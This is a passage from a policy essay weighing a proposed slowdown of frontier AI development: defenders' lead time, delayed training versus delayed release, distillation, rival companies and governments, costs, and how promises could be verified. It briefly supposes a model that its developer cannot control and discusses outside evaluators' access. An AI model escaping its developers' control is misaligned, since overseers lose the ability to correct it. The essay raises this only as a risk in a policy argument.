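Having seven months instead of four would not allow any more of these tasks to be completed, but it would matter a great deal for other work. After someone repairs a flaw in a program, every organisation that uses the program still has to install the repair. If half of the remaining organisations do so each month, about 6 percent are still vulnerable after four months and fewer than 1 percent after seven. If half of the remaining organisations do so every three months, the figures are about 40 and 20 percent.

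The buffer helps defenders only once they know about the capability. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. A developer that took as long to warn defenders would leave them less than six weeks of a four-month buffer. A developer can lengthen the useful part by warning defenders before it releases a model.

Delaying training can shorten the buffer. If a leading company trains a model six weeks late while developers of open-weight models continue at their own pace, the capability becomes widely available on the same date, but defenders see it only about 2.6 months earlier instead of four. If the company trained the model on time and gave it to defenders six weeks before release, they would keep their four months. They would gain up to six weeks more if other developers needed the released model to catch up.

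Some developers do need access to a stronger model, because they train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Delaying release is therefore the better choice against misuse, as long as defenders get early access. But only slower training addresses the danger from a model that its developer cannot control.

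### Refusals and rivals

Amodei's colleagues and competitors agreed with him quickly but were slower to reduce their pace. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither went ahead.

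A company that slows down alone can delay the frontier only until the next company catches up. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. One company can therefore gain a few months, and all American companies together perhaps six to 12. Amodei's "extra year or two" is longer than that, so his plan needs either China's cooperation or a larger lead. He wants both, and supports tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The lead may also be worth more than it seems if, as thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Chinese developers find it easier to follow the frontier than to advance it.

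President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His administration has agreed to a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, which could shorten the perception lag but doesn't slow deployment. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's support for export controls makes that suspicion hard to remove, even if the controls make a slowdown tolerable to Americans.

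Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September. A company can hold back a model when its own tests find a problem, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but this doesn't slow down a competitor that doesn't look for problems.

Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *Part 2*, Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. The blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all of those states.

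### What a slowdown costs

Amodei himself describes the benefits a slowdown would postpone. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. If faster AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a one-year delay would result in a million more deaths. If deaths are all that count, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that killed a billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. People who disagree about the slowdown often disagree about whether a year of work would reduce the risk that much.

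The downside of a slowdown also depends on what people slow. Postponing the next training run takes nothing away from people who use today's models, but slowing the spread of those models withholds benefits that already exist and reduces what people learn from adopting them.

A slowdown can also give the people who control it more power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Freedom Bunker quotes the opposite concern from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He objects that officials with the power to stop AI would need oversight too, and that rules only large companies can afford to follow would keep out new ones. A company that withholds a model from the public but uses it internally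 gains an advantage that nobody else can match or inspect. Embedded evaluators would make that use less secret, but the company would keep its advantage.

Some promises are easier to verify than others. A large training run uses so many chips and so much electricity that an outsider with access would almost certainly notice it. It is harder to check that nobody used a finished model to improve its successor for 14 days, especially since safety research is exempt and the same experiment may both study safety and help improve the successor. According to thezvi, the companies are giving evaluators some access, but less than an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Under an agreement between countries, inspectors would also have to convince each government that they weren't spying for the other.

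### When extra time closes the gap

Extra time helps only if people can use it before the danger arrives. Suppose a new capability will arrive in six months and its safeguard takes ten months to build. If staff start now, society will be exposed for four months, and delaying the capability by four months would remove that exposure.

Now suppose they can't begin until they have the new model to study. The safeguard then arrives ten months after the capability, whether the capability comes in month 6 or month 10, so the delay postpones the exposure without shortening it. If they can do half the work beforehand, they finish that half in month 5, and the other half takes five months after the new model appears, with or without the delay.

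Amodei's comparison with bacteria therefore matters more than the length of the pause. If current models are similar enough to the dangerous ones, researchers have plenty to study during a pause. If the decisive problems appear only in more capable models, it is better to build those models slowly and restrict their use while researchers study them. A waiting period after training, unlike a later start to training, gives researchers those models to study.

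Developers can also catch up after a delay and lose the time it gained. Anthropic's small-scale research continues during its delay, and the chips it has ordered may keep arriving. If this makes its next model larger or better designed, capability could return to the level it would have reached without the delay. Unlike a later starting date, a limit on the rate of progress prevents this.

Governments can also waste the time a slowdown gives them. If a legislature waits until the slowdown ends to start debating a law, its response lag will be as long as before. Passing the law during the slowdown and leaving only its activation for later would shorten the lag for every danger the law covers, even after progress returned to its old speed.

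Anthropic's delay will soon give some evidence about whether a company uses the extra time well. The number of staff it has moved measures effort and does not show that its models are any safer. The company has promised to postpone training again if its security and alignment work has not progressed enough by January, but it will judge its own progress. Evaluators could make the promise more credible by publishing in advance what progress they expect to see and reporting in January whether they saw it.
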